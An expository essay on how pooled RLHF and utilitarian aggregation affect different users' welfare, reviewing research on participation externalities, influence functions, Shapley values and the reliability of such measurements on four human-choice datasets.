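Mean welfare rises steadily in the direction of the average preference vector θ̄, so its highest point lies on the boundary of the impact space, usually at a corner. Actual models lie strictly inside, because the logistic rule never gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1. Proposition 1 in the paper therefore describes the utilitarian optimum as the limit of models with parameters νθ̄ as the number ν grows. The probability that the model picks the response with the higher average utility then approaches 1.

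In the original example with two problems, the parameters are (ν/3, ν):

| ν | Chance of frank answer | Chance of plain answer | Welfare of A | Welfare of B and C (each) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 73% | 0.322 | 0.033 | 0.129 |
| 3 | 73% | 95% | 0.804 | −0.005 | 0.265 |
| 10 | 97% | over 99.9% | 1.414 | −0.216 | 0.328 |
| Limit | 100% | 100% | 1.5 | −0.25 | 0.333 |

A gains throughout. B and C gain a little at first, because the model takes up plain wording faster than frankness, and then lose as it becomes firmly frank. Wojtowicz and colleagues give a general formula for the effect of scaling up a model with parameters θ:

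dU_n(νθ)/dν = E_z[(α_z·θ_n)(α_z·θ) σ′(ν α_z·θ)]

The first two factors have the same sign when the user prefers the response that the model is more likely to give. The last factor is the slope of the logistic curve, which is greatest when the two responses are equally likely. Scaling therefore helps users who mostly prefer the likelier response when the probabilities are close, and harms users who mostly prefer the other one.

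Proposition 5 bounds the total welfare lost with a finite model. If m is the smallest non-zero size of α_z·θ̄ across the choice problems, the share of the best possible welfare lost at scale ν is at most 2e^(−νm). In the example m is ⅓, so at ν = 10 the loss is at most 7.1%, though the actual loss is 1.7%. As the average user approaches indifference about some choice, the bound weakens and the scale needed to guarantee a given accuracy grows without limit. A developer who has to keep parameters small may not be able to reach that scale.

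Such near-ties make little difference to the group's total welfare, since gains and losses almost cancel, but they may matter a great deal to individuals. Suppose A's weight on frankness is 4.1 instead of 5, barely more than B's and C's combined 4. At ν = 10, the model is then frank only 58% of the time. Mean welfare is within 3% of the optimum, but A gets 0.42 instead of the 1.28 she would get at the optimum, and B and C get 0.17 each instead of −0.25. A developer who tracked only the mean would see almost no difference between this model and the optimal one, even though they treat the users very differently.

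### Are preferences linear in fixed features?

All of this assumes that utility is linear in φ. The assumption comes partly from how developers build reward models. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) explain in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that a reward model can be viewed as a network that turns a response into a list of numbers, called features, followed by a final layer that takes their weighted sum. If the network stays fixed, the reward is linear in those features. They also assume that the features are rich enough to capture each person's preferences. For language models, *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) links this assumption to the linear representation hypothesis, which it takes to mean that a model's numerical encoding of text is rich enough for people's preferences to be linear in it. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) repeats an older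 argument by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell that linear rewards are generally sufficient because a designer can build any nonlinearity into the features.

However, a linear reward can represent only the preferences that the designer's choice of features allows. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives an example with three responses that score 0, 1 and 2 on a single feature. A linear reward can rank them in ascending or descending order, but not in any of the other four orders. If the feature is caution, the reward cannot represent a user who likes a moderate amount best. Adding the square of caution as a second feature solves the problem. A user with a weight of 2 on caution and −1 on its square gets utilities of 0, 1 and 0, so she prefers the middle response.

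The difficulty returns as the number of responses grows. There are m! ways to rank m responses, but Ge and colleagues note that, with a fixed number of features, the number of rankings a linear reward can produce grows no faster than a power of m.

Wojtowicz and colleagues used four datasets of human choices to check whether adding squared features would change their results. The choices were about kidney patients, food donations, trolley problems (Moral Machine) and chatbot answers (Community Alignment). For each person, they fitted a linear and a quadratic model to some of the choices and used each model to predict the rest. They scored the predictions by accuracy and by log loss (lower is better), which penalises confident mistakes. They also calculated the welfare a group would lose if its utilities were really quadratic but the developer chose the utilitarian model as though they were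 linear.

| Dataset | Log loss, linear / quadratic | Accuracy, linear / quadratic | Correlation of individual welfare | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney patients | 0.285 / 0.263 | 87.8% / 89.1% | 0.94 | 1.1% |
| Food donations | 0.447 / 0.542 | 79.5% / 77.6% | 0.95 | 0.9% |
| Moral Machine | 1.005 / 2.024 | 60.1% / 58.6% | 0.91 | 1.7% |
| Community Alignment | 0.512 / 0.544 | 74.5% / 77.3% | 0.79 | 4.0% |

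The quadratic model did better on both measures only for kidney patients. Some of the kidney questions appeared more than once, and people answered them inconsistently enough that no model could exceed 93.1% accuracy. The quadratic model reached 92.5% and the linear one 89.9%. Preferences about kidney patients therefore seem to be nonlinear, but using the linear model would reduce welfare by only about 1%, because the two models rarely disagree about which patient the group as a whole would favour.

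On the other datasets, the quadratic model had a higher log loss than the linear one. Wojtowicz and colleagues attribute this mainly to overfitting, because with only 45 to 69 choices per person, the extra terms pick up noise. For Community Alignment, they add that the features are already a nonlinear summary of the text. This is a good reason to use the linear model, but it does not show that people's preferences are linear. On Moral Machine, even the linear model had a log loss of 1.005, worse than the 0.69 from predicting 50% every time, so the fitted preference vectors made people look more decided than they were.

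The welfare results were weakest for chatbot answers, which are the closest of the four to a shared assistant. A loss of 4.0% is still small, but a correlation of 0.79 means that the choice of model noticeably changes some individuals' welfare. The check also cannot detect features that are missing altogether. The Community Alignment analysis uses 15 features to describe responses, and Wojtowicz and colleagues do not claim that 15 would be enough in practice. If a developer measured playfulness but not mentions of goblins, squaring playfulness would not reveal the missing feature.

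Training can also change the features. Theorem 1 is exact when the developer freezes the network that produces the features and trains only the final weights. If training also changes the network, the same response has different feature values afterwards, and each old weight no longer applies to the same feature. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees then hold only for an approximation, and leave the size of the error to future work. Nasipuri and colleagues suggest a way to gauge a related error. They let each response's reward deviate from the linear formula, and find the smallest total deviation that satisfies every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as possible. But a developer can compute these deviations only for responses that people have already compared, and a deployed model mostly produces new ones.

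### Whose questions count?

The impact vector also depends on how often each choice problem comes up, which a developer can only estimate before release. The utilitarian optimum is not very sensitive to errors in this estimate, because it picks the response with the higher average utility in each problem, however rare the problem is. But the estimate does affect who appears to gain or lose. If frankness is at stake in only a tenth of the assistant's use, the frank, plain model has an impact of (0.05, 0.45), and the welfare of B and C rises from −0.25 to 0.35. They do worse than with a coin flip only if frankness is at stake more than a third of the time.

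The welfare formula scores every person on the same choice problems, which is another assumption that Wojtowicz and colleagues do not list among their limitations. It suits kidney allocation, where everyone can care about every decision. It also works for private chats if everyone asks the same mix of questions. It fails when users ask different things and care only about their own answers.

Each user then needs an impact vector of her own, averaged over her own questions:

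U_n(θ) = θ_n·ψ_n(θ)

Suppose that all of A's chats involve a choice between frankness and caution, while all of B's and C's involve a choice between plain and technical wording. Nobody's tastes have changed, but the frank, plain model now gives A a welfare of 2.5 and B and C 0.5 each, so the conflict has disappeared.

Differences in how often users face a choice can also reverse the decision. If the choice between frankness and caution comes up in a quarter of A's chats and half of B's and C's, frankness is worth 5 × ¼ = 1.25 to A, while caution is worth 2 × ½ = 1 each to B and C, or 2 in total. The utilitarian optimum then becomes cautious. Scoring everyone on the same problems can therefore exaggerate a conflict or settle it in favour of the wrong person.

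The set of impacts that a shared model can reach also loses the convexity in Theorem 1. Suppose the possible answers to A's questions differ by one unit of frankness, while those to B's differ by two. A model frank enough to move A's impact halfway to its maximum moves B's four fifths of the way. No single model moves both exactly halfway, although a lottery between a model that answers by coin flip and a fully frank one would do so on average. The reachable pairs of impacts form a curve. A developer could restore convexity by including each user's identity in the features, with separate weights for each user, but the model would then behave differently for each of them and would no longer be a compromise that they all have to share.

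## How is one person's effect on another measured, and how reliable are the measurements?

A developer could measure how much A's feedback harms B by training the model twice, once with A's data and once without, and comparing B's welfare under the two versions. With impact vectors, the comparison takes one subtraction and one inner product. Wojtowicz and colleagues tried the method on four sets of human choices, then recalculated the person-to-person effects from different answers by the same people. The effects stayed much the same in only one of the four sets. The results also depend on what "without A" means and on how one compares A's gain with B's loss.

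### Leaving one person out

Wojtowicz and colleagues call the difference between the two versions the participation externality. Let ψ be the impact of the model trained on everyone's data. Let ψ₋ₙ be the impact of the model trained without person n, with everyone else's weight scaled up to fill the gap. The effect of n's participation on person m is

Γ_{n,m} = θ_m·(ψ − ψ₋ₙ)

In the example with three users, A has the preference vector (5, 1), and B and C both have (−2, 1). Under the utilitarian rule, they get the frank, plain model, whose impact is (¼, ¼). Without A, the average preference vector is (−2, 1), and B and C get the cautious, plain model, whose impact is (−¼, ¼). A's participation therefore shifts the impact by (½, 0), which raises A's utility by 2.5 and lowers B's and C's by 1.0 each. If B or C is absent instead, the other two users still get the frank, plain model, so neither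 B's nor C's participation affects anyone.

Adding up n's effects on everyone else, with each person's welfare weight, gives

Γ_{n,−n} = Σ_{m≠n} w_m Γ_{n,m}

For A this is −⅔, since each person has a weight of ⅓. Her pivot payment would be the same amount. She gains 2.5 and the others lose 2.0 between them, so mean welfare is higher with her than without her, and the negative total does not mean that the developer should exclude her.

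Participation externalities can also be positive, and their size depends on how the developer trains the model. Suppose the developer uses pooled RLHF instead of the utilitarian rule. A picks the frank answer 99.3% of the time, while B and C each pick it 11.9% of the time. In this simple case, the trained model gives the frank answer at the average rate, 41%. Without B, the rate would be 56%. B's participation therefore makes the model more cautious, which leaves C better off by 0.15 and A worse off by 0.36. B helps C much as black listeners in Waldfogel's radio markets helped one another, by adding to the demand for something they both want.

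### Giving one answer slightly more weight

A developer deciding which data to collect may want to know what a few more answers of a certain kind would do. For this purpose Wojtowicz and colleagues define the marginal externality, γ. It is the rate at which a person's welfare changes when one source of training data gets slightly more weight. A source is one person's answers to one choice problem, such as A's choices between frank and cautious replies. For pooled RLHF, they derive a formula for a source's effect on the group's welfare:

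γ_{n,z} = (σ(α_z·θ_n) − σ(α_z·θ̂)) × (α_z·η)

The first factor is the probability that person n picks the first response, minus the probability that the trained model, with parameters θ̂, picks it. If the two probabilities are equal, giving her answers more weight has no effect.

The second factor measures how much the choice problem matters for welfare. The vector η is the same for every source:

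η = H⁻¹ E_z[σ′(α_z·θ̂)(α_z·θ̄) α_z]

H is the average of σ′(α_z·θ̂) α_z α_zᵀ over the training data, and it measures how strongly the rest of the data limit a change in the parameters. The expectation is taken over the problems that come up in use. It equals the same kind of matrix, averaged over those problems, multiplied by θ̄, the average preference vector. When training and use contain the same mix of problems, the two matrices cancel and η is θ̄. The second factor is then the strength of the average user's preference for the first response. When the mixes differ, answers to problems that are scarce in training count for more. If frankness were at stake in a tenth of the example's training comparisons but half of the assistant's use, the second factor for frankness would be five times as large.

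With matching mixes, A picks the frank answer 58 percentage points more often than the pooled model does, and the average user's weight on frankness is ⅓. Multiplying the two gives γ of about 0.19, so shifting 1% of the training weight to A's answers about frankness would raise mean welfare by about 0.002. γ is about −0.10 for B and the same for C. All three users agree with the model about plain wording, so γ is zero for their answers on that problem. The values cancel out across the data, as they always do on average under pooled RLHF.

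A's γ is positive because the formula averages over the whole group, including A, and her own gain outweighs the losses of B and C. Replacing the average user's preference for frankness with B's gives her effect on B alone, which is 0.58 × (−2), or about −1.17. A developer who looked only at the group figure would give A more weight without noticing that this harms B and C.

Wojtowicz and colleagues describe γ as the alignment version of an influence function, a tool from statistics that measures how a fitted model changes when one data point is given slightly more weight. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, used it to estimate the effect of removing a training example without retraining the model. For a logistic regression that recognised handwritten digits, their estimates closely matched the changes they saw when they retrained it. The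 theory assumes that the training loss is strictly convex, meaning it curves upwards everywhere. Neural networks usually violate this assumption, but Koh and Liang found that the estimates were still informative for these networks.

They also worked out that, in logistic regression, examples have more influence when the model fits them badly. Examples unlike the rest of the data also have more influence, because few others counteract their effect on the model. This may help explain the *LLM Hypnosis* experiment, in which a few ratings changed a model's answers about an animal that nobody else had rated.

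Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied influence functions to a reward model built on a language model with eight billion parameters. To make this feasible, they compressed the data stored for each training example from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. They flipped some labels to favour long or flattering answers, and influence functions detected the flipped labels better than several other methods, including asking GPT-4o. Human reviewers then checked 100 comparisons that the method had flagged in the original dataset and judged 47 of them mislabelled.

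Min and colleagues measured how ratings influenced the reward model's errors on a set of trusted answers. If a developer replaced the trusted answers with one group of users' choices, the same calculation would estimate how each person's ratings affect the reward model's fit to that group. This would make it feasible to estimate something like γ for large models, although a reward model's fit only roughly predicts how the assistant will treat people.

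The effect of slightly reducing a person's weight can be a poor guide to the effect of leaving them out. Under the utilitarian rule, the model stays frank if A gets slightly less weight but becomes cautious if she is removed. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, found a related problem with influence functions. Removing a whole group of examples can change a model so much that estimates based on tiny changes become inaccurate. Adding a second-order term improved the estimates for linear models.

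### What does "without A" mean?

Measuring A's effect on B requires a comparison with training without A, and "without A" has no uniquely correct meaning. Wojtowicz and colleagues give A's weight to the remaining users, as if she had never been asked for her preferences. A developer could instead keep her share of the data but replace her answers with coin flips, which treats her as having no preference. Under pooled RLHF, A's participation harms B by 0.29 under the first method and 0.16 under the second.

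Leaving people out one at a time also misses their combined effect. *Absolute Shapley Value* (2020) describes an extreme case in which a dataset contains two identical examples. Removing either may change nothing, so each appears worthless. Similarly, all three users in the example want plain wording, but the model would still use it if any one of them were left out, so none of them gets credit for it.

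The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, deals with this by averaging over many groups. *What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) uses it to value training data. If people join the training set one at a time, a person's Shapley value is the average change in the model's performance when she joins, taken over all possible orders. *Beta Shapley* (2021) explains that this gives every group size equal weight, whereas leave-one-out uses only one size.

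Ghorbani and Zou show that, apart from a constant multiplier, only the Shapley value has the following three properties. It gives nothing to data that never affect performance, and equal amounts to data that always contribute equally. It is also additive: if performance is the sum of several scores, a person's value is the sum of her values for each score. Additivity means that a person's value can be calculated separately for each user's welfare. The table shows these calculations for the example, starting from a model that flips a coin when nobody has joined.

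| Effect of participation | Leave-one-out, utilitarian rule | Shapley, utilitarian rule | Leave-one-out, pooled RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| A on herself | 2.50 | 2.17 | 0.73 |
| A on B | −1.00 | −0.75 | −0.29 |
| B on A | 0 | −0.33 | −0.36 |
| B on C | 0 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

Under the utilitarian rule, leave-one-out attributes the whole conflict to A because she alone is decisive. The Shapley value also accounts for B and C pulling the model away from what A wants, which is closer to Coase's view of harm as reciprocal. The Shapley effects on B sum to B's actual welfare of −0.25 (−0.75 from A and 0.25 each from B and C), whereas the leave-one-out effects on B sum to −1.0.

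The better measure depends on the purpose. If A asks the developer to delete her data, leave-one-out measures how the deletion would affect B. The Shapley value is more suitable for dividing responsibility for the finished model among everyone who shaped it, although it also depends on how the model would treat small groups that the developer would never serve on their own.

Ghorbani and Zou also found Shapley values useful for finding mislabelled examples. In three datasets, they inspected the lowest-valued examples first. Ranking by Shapley value revealed the mislabelled ones early in every case, while ranking by leave-one-out worked reasonably well for logistic regression but about as badly as random inspection for the other two models. They also valued medical data from 22 British health centres. Nottingham's data had a clearly negative value for predicting colon cancer, so adding them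 tended to make the predictions worse. Ghorbani and Zou suspected that this was because patients who developed the disease were typically older in the overall data but not in Nottingham's. If the predictions got worse for other people, this would be a participation externality of one group on another, measured in accuracy instead of welfare.

Exact Shapley values require a model for every possible group, and the number of groups doubles with each additional person. This matters less once the preference vectors are known, because averaging the members' vectors then gives the utilitarian model for a group. A developer could estimate the values with little computation by sampling thousands of random orders in which people join the group.

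Retraining a real language model for each group would take far more computation, and one person's effect would be hard to detect. *Accelerated Shapley Value Approximation for Data Evaluation* (2023) notes that a single data point can contribute only a limited amount when the dataset is large. *Neural Dynamic Data Valuation via Stochastic State-Adjoint Trajectories* (2024) says these measures can be unstable because training involves randomness. A developer with a million raters would probably have to leave out whole groups of them to see any effect.

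### Four sets of human choices

Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated participation externalities from the same four datasets that they used to compare linear and quadratic preferences:

- **Kidney allocation.** People chose which of two patients should receive a kidney. Five features described each patient, including years on the waiting list and expected years of life gained.
- **412 Food Rescue.** Nineteen people with a stake in a food charity each made 45 choices about which recipient should get a donation. The seven features included poverty, distance and the time since the last donation.
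- **Moral Machine.** Visitors to a website decided which of two groups a vehicle should spare in trolley problems. Twenty features recorded which types of character were in each group, such as children, doctors or dogs.
- **Community Alignment.** People compared chatbot answers. Wojtowicz and colleagues kept the 2,387 people with at least 20 responses. A language model converted the answers to numbers, which the researchers reduced to 15 interpretable features.

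They fitted a logistic regression for each person that predicts her choices from the differences between the options, and used the fitted weights as her preference vector. A penalty on large weights keeps the estimates from growing without limit when someone's choices are perfectly consistent. They treated the problems in each dataset as the deployment distribution, which let them compute every model's impact exactly.

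Community Alignment is the most relevant of the four datasets to a shared assistant. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) created it for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* because they suspected that existing datasets could not reveal many of the ways people disagree. For example, if every answer offered to a grieving user is secular, nobody can show a preference for a religious one, so the data can't be used to measure any externality that arises from that difference.

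Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For everyday requests, such as travel advice, people chose among answers that varied along two dimensions, from traditional to secular values and from concern with security to self-expression. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same requests freely. In every country, people's scores centred on the balanced answers but spread widely in both directions. The models' English answers were almost all secular and self-expressive. Of the people surveyed, 59% were more traditional than any of the models, more concerned with security than any of them, or both.

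Part of this contrast may come from how the study calculated the scores. Each person saw 20 of the 60 requests, and about 70% of the requests concerned these two dimensions. If those requests were split evenly between the two, a person's score on each dimension came from about seven choices at most, while a model's score came from about three times as many answers. Chance would therefore spread people's scores more widely than the models'. But it would not explain why people's scores were centred near the middle while all 21 models leaned the same way.

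Zhang and colleagues got more varied answers from one model by asking it to write four answers representing diverse values. The share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one answer that emphasised security rose from 30% to 53%. They used this method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people from the same five countries. A data-labelling company paid participants between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. Participants chose among four answers at each turn of a conversation, and three of the four were deliberately varied at the first turn. Two thirds of the comparisons were in languages other than English. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how often people disagree about the same answers.

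The deliberate variety makes preferences easier to detect, but it complicates measuring externalities. Wojtowicz and colleagues use these comparisons as their deployment distribution, although an ordinary assistant would rarely choose between answers so far apart in values. Their results may therefore exaggerate the amount of conflict in everyday use. The choices also came from paid annotators, whose preferences may differ from those of an assistant's users.

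### Do the measurements repeat?

A reliable measurement should give similar results when repeated. Wojtowicz and colleagues randomly split each person's choices in half, estimated all the person-to-person externalities from each half, and correlated the two sets of estimates. A correlation of 1 would mean that both sets showed the same pattern of effects, and 0 would mean that they were unrelated.

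| Dataset | Features | Choices per person | Choices per feature | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 5 | 480 | 96 | 0.90 |
| 412 Food Rescue | 7 | 45 | 6.4 | 0.46 |
| Community Alignment | 15 | 57 | 3.8 | 0.39 |
| Moral Machine | 20 | 69 | 3.5 | 0.08 |

Reliability is lower in the datasets with fewer choices per feature. This would be expected if the main problem is too little data about each person, though the datasets also differ in other ways. (The figure for Moral Machine is puzzling, because Wojtowicz and colleagues say they kept people with 100 to 500 responses.) If the pattern holds, asking each person more questions would help. But at the kidney study's 96 choices per feature, a chatbot developer using 15 features would need about 1,440 choices from each person.

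The correlations understate the reliability of the full datasets, because each half contains only half of the choices. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard correction for this, gives about 0.95 for kidney allocation, 0.63 for food donations, 0.56 for Community Alignment and 0.15 for Moral Machine. The correction is only approximate here because externalities are not simple averages of people's answers. Even after correction, the measured externalities contain a lot of noise in Community Alignment and are mostly noise in Moral Machine.

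A map of who affects whom is therefore trustworthy only for kidney allocation. Wojtowicz and colleagues also present a map for 100 people from Community Alignment, and describe their method as a microscope for seeing where individual effects come from, but this map is too unreliable to establish that one particular annotator harms another. They average the effects within demographic groups too, which should cancel some of the noise, but they do not report how reliable those averages are. The largest individual effects need particular care, because selecting the most extreme of many noisy estimates also selects the largest errors. This matters for welfare floors, where a few people can account for most of the measured externalities.

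Wojtowicz and colleagues tested whether preferences are linear by recalculating the externalities with quadratic preferences. The new externalities correlated with the original ones at 0.97 for kidney allocation, 0.92 for food donations, 0.58 for Moral Machine and 0.47 for Community Alignment. They argue that the two low figures reflect noisy data, since using different halves of the data changed the results at least as much. This is fair, but the test therefore has little power on those two datasets, and the noise could hide a real effect of the choice of model on chatbot externalities.

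Even a high correlation between halves can miss errors that both halves share, such as features that omit something people care about. The kidney results are stable and hold when the model changes, which is good evidence that they reflect how people answered these questions. They don't show whether the same people would want a hospital to follow those answers.

### Comparing one person's gain with another's loss

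The size of a preference vector is hard to interpret even with unlimited data, because under the choice rule more consistent choices give a larger vector, whether the consistency comes from strong feelings or from careful choosing. If a person's feelings and her carelessness both doubled, her choices would look the same.

The penalty in the fitting procedure also distorts the measurements. In a model with a single feature and a penalty of the size that Wojtowicz and colleagues used, a person who always chooses the cautious answer has a fitted weight on caution of about 2.1 after 20 choices and about 3.4 after 100. A person who answers more questions therefore appears to care more about caution than one who answers fewer, even if both make the same choice every time. Wojtowicz and colleagues vary a precision parameter, β, which makes everyone's choices more or less consistent, but it scales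 all the vectors together and so cannot correct for differences between people.

The direction of B's vector, without its length, is enough to tell which of two finished models B prefers and to express her loss as a share of the most she could gain. But adding B's loss to A's gain requires a common scale. The utilitarian rule also requires one, because longer vectors shift the average more.

The economist Amartya Sen questioned whether Harsanyi's theorem, which Wojtowicz and colleagues cite to justify adding welfare, supports utilitarianism. Expected-utility theory assigns numbers to outcomes so that a person always prefers the gamble with the higher average number. These numbers describe her preferences among gambles but do not necessarily measure how well off she is. Weymark, who had helped formalise this objection, describes it in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*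 (2005) as a mismatch between two kinds of utility. On this view, expected-utility theory supplies only ordinal utility, which ranks options, but Harsanyi's conclusion needs cardinal utility, in which the sizes of differences are meaningful.

*Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* reports that the philosopher John Broome calls the doubt about what the numbers mean "the standard objection". Broome and Mathias Risse have proposed an answer to it that draws on measurement theory. Weymark accepts that they identified a feature of expected-utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but argues that their proposal is inadequate on normative grounds. Another defence of Harsanyi is that "well-being" never referred to one exact scale before decision theory supplied one. If so, adopting the expected-utility scale makes a vague idea precise rather than misrepresenting a truer scale.

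Even if we accept this defence, it does not justify adding up the fitted vectors. Their scale comes from how consistently people choose between definite options, while the scale of Harsanyi's utilities comes from people's preferences among gambles. The theorem also does not determine how to scale one person's utility against another's. Doubling all of B's utilities and halving her weight gives the same social ranking, so "equal weights" has no definite meaning until someone fixes the scale.

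One common way to fix the scale is to count each person's best possible outcome as 1. In the example, A's best possible welfare is 1.5, while B's and C's is 0.75 each. Dividing by these amounts lowers A's weight on frankness from 5 to 3.33 and raises B's and C's weights on caution from 2 to 2.67 each. B and C together now outweigh A, so the utilitarian optimum becomes cautious. Leaving out A no longer changes the result, but leaving out either B or C makes the model frank. Everyone's answers are the same as before, but A, who was the only person imposing an externality on the original scale, now imposes none, and B and C each impose one on her.

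## What spillovers does ordinary preference training create?

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, pooled RLHF has the same effect on each user's welfare as a lottery that, for every question, randomly draws one of the people who labelled it and gives the answer that person would pick. Everyone whose choices enter training therefore shifts the model slightly towards her own taste, which affects everyone else who uses it. Someone with very strong preferences can shift the model no further than someone with weak preferences who chooses consistently.

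### Copying a random labeller

Let μ_z be the share of labels on choice problem z that favour the first response. Pooled RLHF looks for the parameters that make people's picks most probable, which means minimising

−E_z[μ_z log σ(α_z·θ) + (1 − μ_z) log(1 − σ(α_z·θ))]

At the minimum, θ̂, the slope is zero. Since log σ(a) has slope 1 − σ(a) and log(1 − σ(a)) has slope −σ(a), this condition becomes

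E_z[(μ_z − σ(α_z·θ̂)) α_z] = 0

Training therefore ends when the model's choice rates match people's on average, with each problem weighted by its feature difference. If every problem comes up as often in use as in training, the equation also holds for the deployed model. Subtracting ½E_z[α_z] from both averages gives Proposition 4:

ψ(θ̂) = E_z[(μ_z − ½) α_z]

The left side is the trained model's impact. The right side is the impact of copying a randomly drawn labeller's choice, which means picking the first response with probability μ_z. This holds even if people don't follow the Bradley–Terry rule, as long as the model does.

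Take the three users again, and suppose they label without errors. A always picks the frank answer, B and C always pick the cautious one, and all three pick plain wording. The frank answer gets a third of the labels and the plain one gets all of them, so the impact is (½(⅓ − ½), ½(1 − ½)) = (−1/12, ¼). (Because the labels on wording are unanimous, training only approaches this impact as the parameters grow.)

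| Model | Frank answers | Welfare of A | Welfare of B and C (each) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, error-free labels | 33% | −1/6 | 5/12 | 2/9 |
| Pooled, Bradley–Terry labels | 41% | −0.11 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Utilitarian optimum | 100% | 1.5 | −0.25 | 1/3 |

A ends up worse off than she would with a coin flip, although frankness matters more to her than caution does to B and C together. Error-free labels don't reflect how strongly anyone feels, so A's weight on frankness could be 5 or 500 without changing the result. Bradley–Terry labels reflect it slightly, because A picks against her own preference less often than B and C do, but however strongly she feels, she can't pick the frank response more than 100% of the time.

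The identity also gives a simple formula for one person's effect on another. Suppose person n supplies a share λ_n of the labels on every problem, and let ψ_n be the impact of a model trained on her labels alone. The pooled impact is then the weighted average of these individual impacts, and it follows that

Γ_{n,m} = λ_n/(1 − λ_n) × θ_m·(ψ_n − ψ)

A model that copied A would cut B's welfare from 5/12 to −¼, a loss of ⅔. A's participation lowers B's welfare by half that, or ⅓, compared with a loss of 1.0 under the utilitarian rule, where A alone was decisive. Under pooled RLHF, everyone has some effect, though no one is decisive. Among a million equal raters, one person's effect would be about a millionth of the effect of copying that person, while the effect of a like-minded group grows with its share of the labels.

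The trained model matches the lottery's average effects but may give different answers. Suppose we add the third choice problem, in which one answer is both frank and plain and the other is neither. A prefers the first answer, and B and C prefer the second. The lottery gives the frank answer in a third of the frankness problems, the plain answer in all of the wording problems, and the frank and plain answer in a third of the mixed problems. The trained model's rates are one sixth, five sixths and one half, in that order. Both have an impact of (−1/9, 1/9), so each user is as well off with the model as with the lottery.

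### Effects that cancel out

The marginal externalities γ, which are the effects on the group's welfare of giving one source of data slightly more weight, always average zero at the pooled solution, as they did in the example (Theorem 5, first part). This follows from the condition that ends training, because γ is the gap between a person's choice rate and the model's, multiplied by a quantity that is linear in α_z.

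To maximise the group's welfare, a weighting of the data would have to meet the stricter condition that every source with any weight has a γ of zero by itself. Otherwise, the developer could increase the group's welfare by moving weight from a source with a low γ to one with a high γ.

A developer therefore can't tell how large the spillovers are from the fact that training has converged. The effects on a single user cancel in the same way. A's answers about frankness affect B at a rate of −1.17, while B's own answers and C's each affect her at a rate of 0.58. The total is zero even though A is harming B. To find the harm, the developer would have to separate the labels by person, which is impossible once the names have been removed from the dataset.

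Meeting the stricter condition would not protect everyone. Mean welfare in the example is highest when all the labels on frankness come from A, which leaves B and C with welfare of about −0.38 each. The condition still holds because B's and C's answers on that problem no longer carry any weight. The model can also suit some users badly when every γ is zero. If B alone had labelled the data, the model would match her choice rates perfectly and every γ would be zero, however much A disliked the result.

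### How far reweighting can go

Suppose the developer knows who gave each label and can weight each user's labels differently on each problem. By Proposition 7, training can then reproduce a parameter vector θ exactly if and only if, on every problem, α_z·θ lies between the lowest and highest of the users' values α_z·θ_n. Every weighted average of the users' preference vectors meets this condition.

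In the example, raising A's share of the labels on frankness from 33% to 53% makes training return the average vector, (⅓, 1). Mean welfare rises from 0.10 to 0.13, and scaling these parameters up would move welfare towards the optimum of ⅓. But the developer must know the length of each person's preference vector, as well as its direction, to calculate the 53%.

Without names, everyone's labels get the same weight, and by Proposition 8 at most one vector can then reproduce the population's choice rates. (Vectors that no choice problem would distinguish count as one.) In the example with two problems, that vector is about (−0.36, 1), which leans towards caution. Making the pooled model more decisive would not fix it, because scaling up the vector leads to the cautious, plain model, whose mean welfare is ⅙.

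Often no parameter vector fits every rate exactly. With the third problem added, the model would need rates of 41%, 73% and 51%, but parameters that produce the first two give 65% on the third. Training then returns a compromise that depends on which comparisons the developer collected. If people compare answers only on frankness and on wording, the model is frank 41% of the time. If they compare answers only on wording and on the mixed problem, it is frank 28% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues say that the choice of queries cannot change the single point that pooled RLHF reaches, but this is true only when the fit is exact.

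### What names would add

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, had already analysed pooled labels without assuming linear preferences. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the labeller is. In their example, a company asks users of a college-admissions assistant whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most of its customers are well off and prefer other content, so the assistant learns to mention the grant less. The majority gains slightly, while poorer students lose advice they need about paying for college.

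Their main theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs of responses drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each response any score. Under these assumptions, the reward model ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a response beats another. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that the Borda winner can differ from the option that would beat every other option head to head.

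The option with the highest Borda count can also differ from the one with the highest average value. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives an example with three equally common types of reader. The first values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second has the reverse preferences, and the third values only a medium summary, at 1. Long and short summaries each have an average value of 4/3 and medium ones only 1, but the medium summary has the highest Borda count because it gets 50.3% of the picks against each of the others.

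Shirali and colleagues prove that no amount of anonymous data is enough to reliably determine which response has the higher average value, even with only two responses and two types of user. For example, three people who all mildly preferred caution could choose the frank response 41% of the time, the same rate as A, B and C, who on average prefer frankness.

The distortion comes from the shape of the logistic curve. If m is the average strength of preference for a response and V is its variance across people, then

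share of labels ≈ σ(m) + ½σ″(m)V

For frankness, m is ⅓ and V is about 10.9. The first term alone gives 58%, which is how often a model with the average person's preferences would be frank. Accounting for disagreement lowers the estimate to 36%, which is closer to the true 41%.

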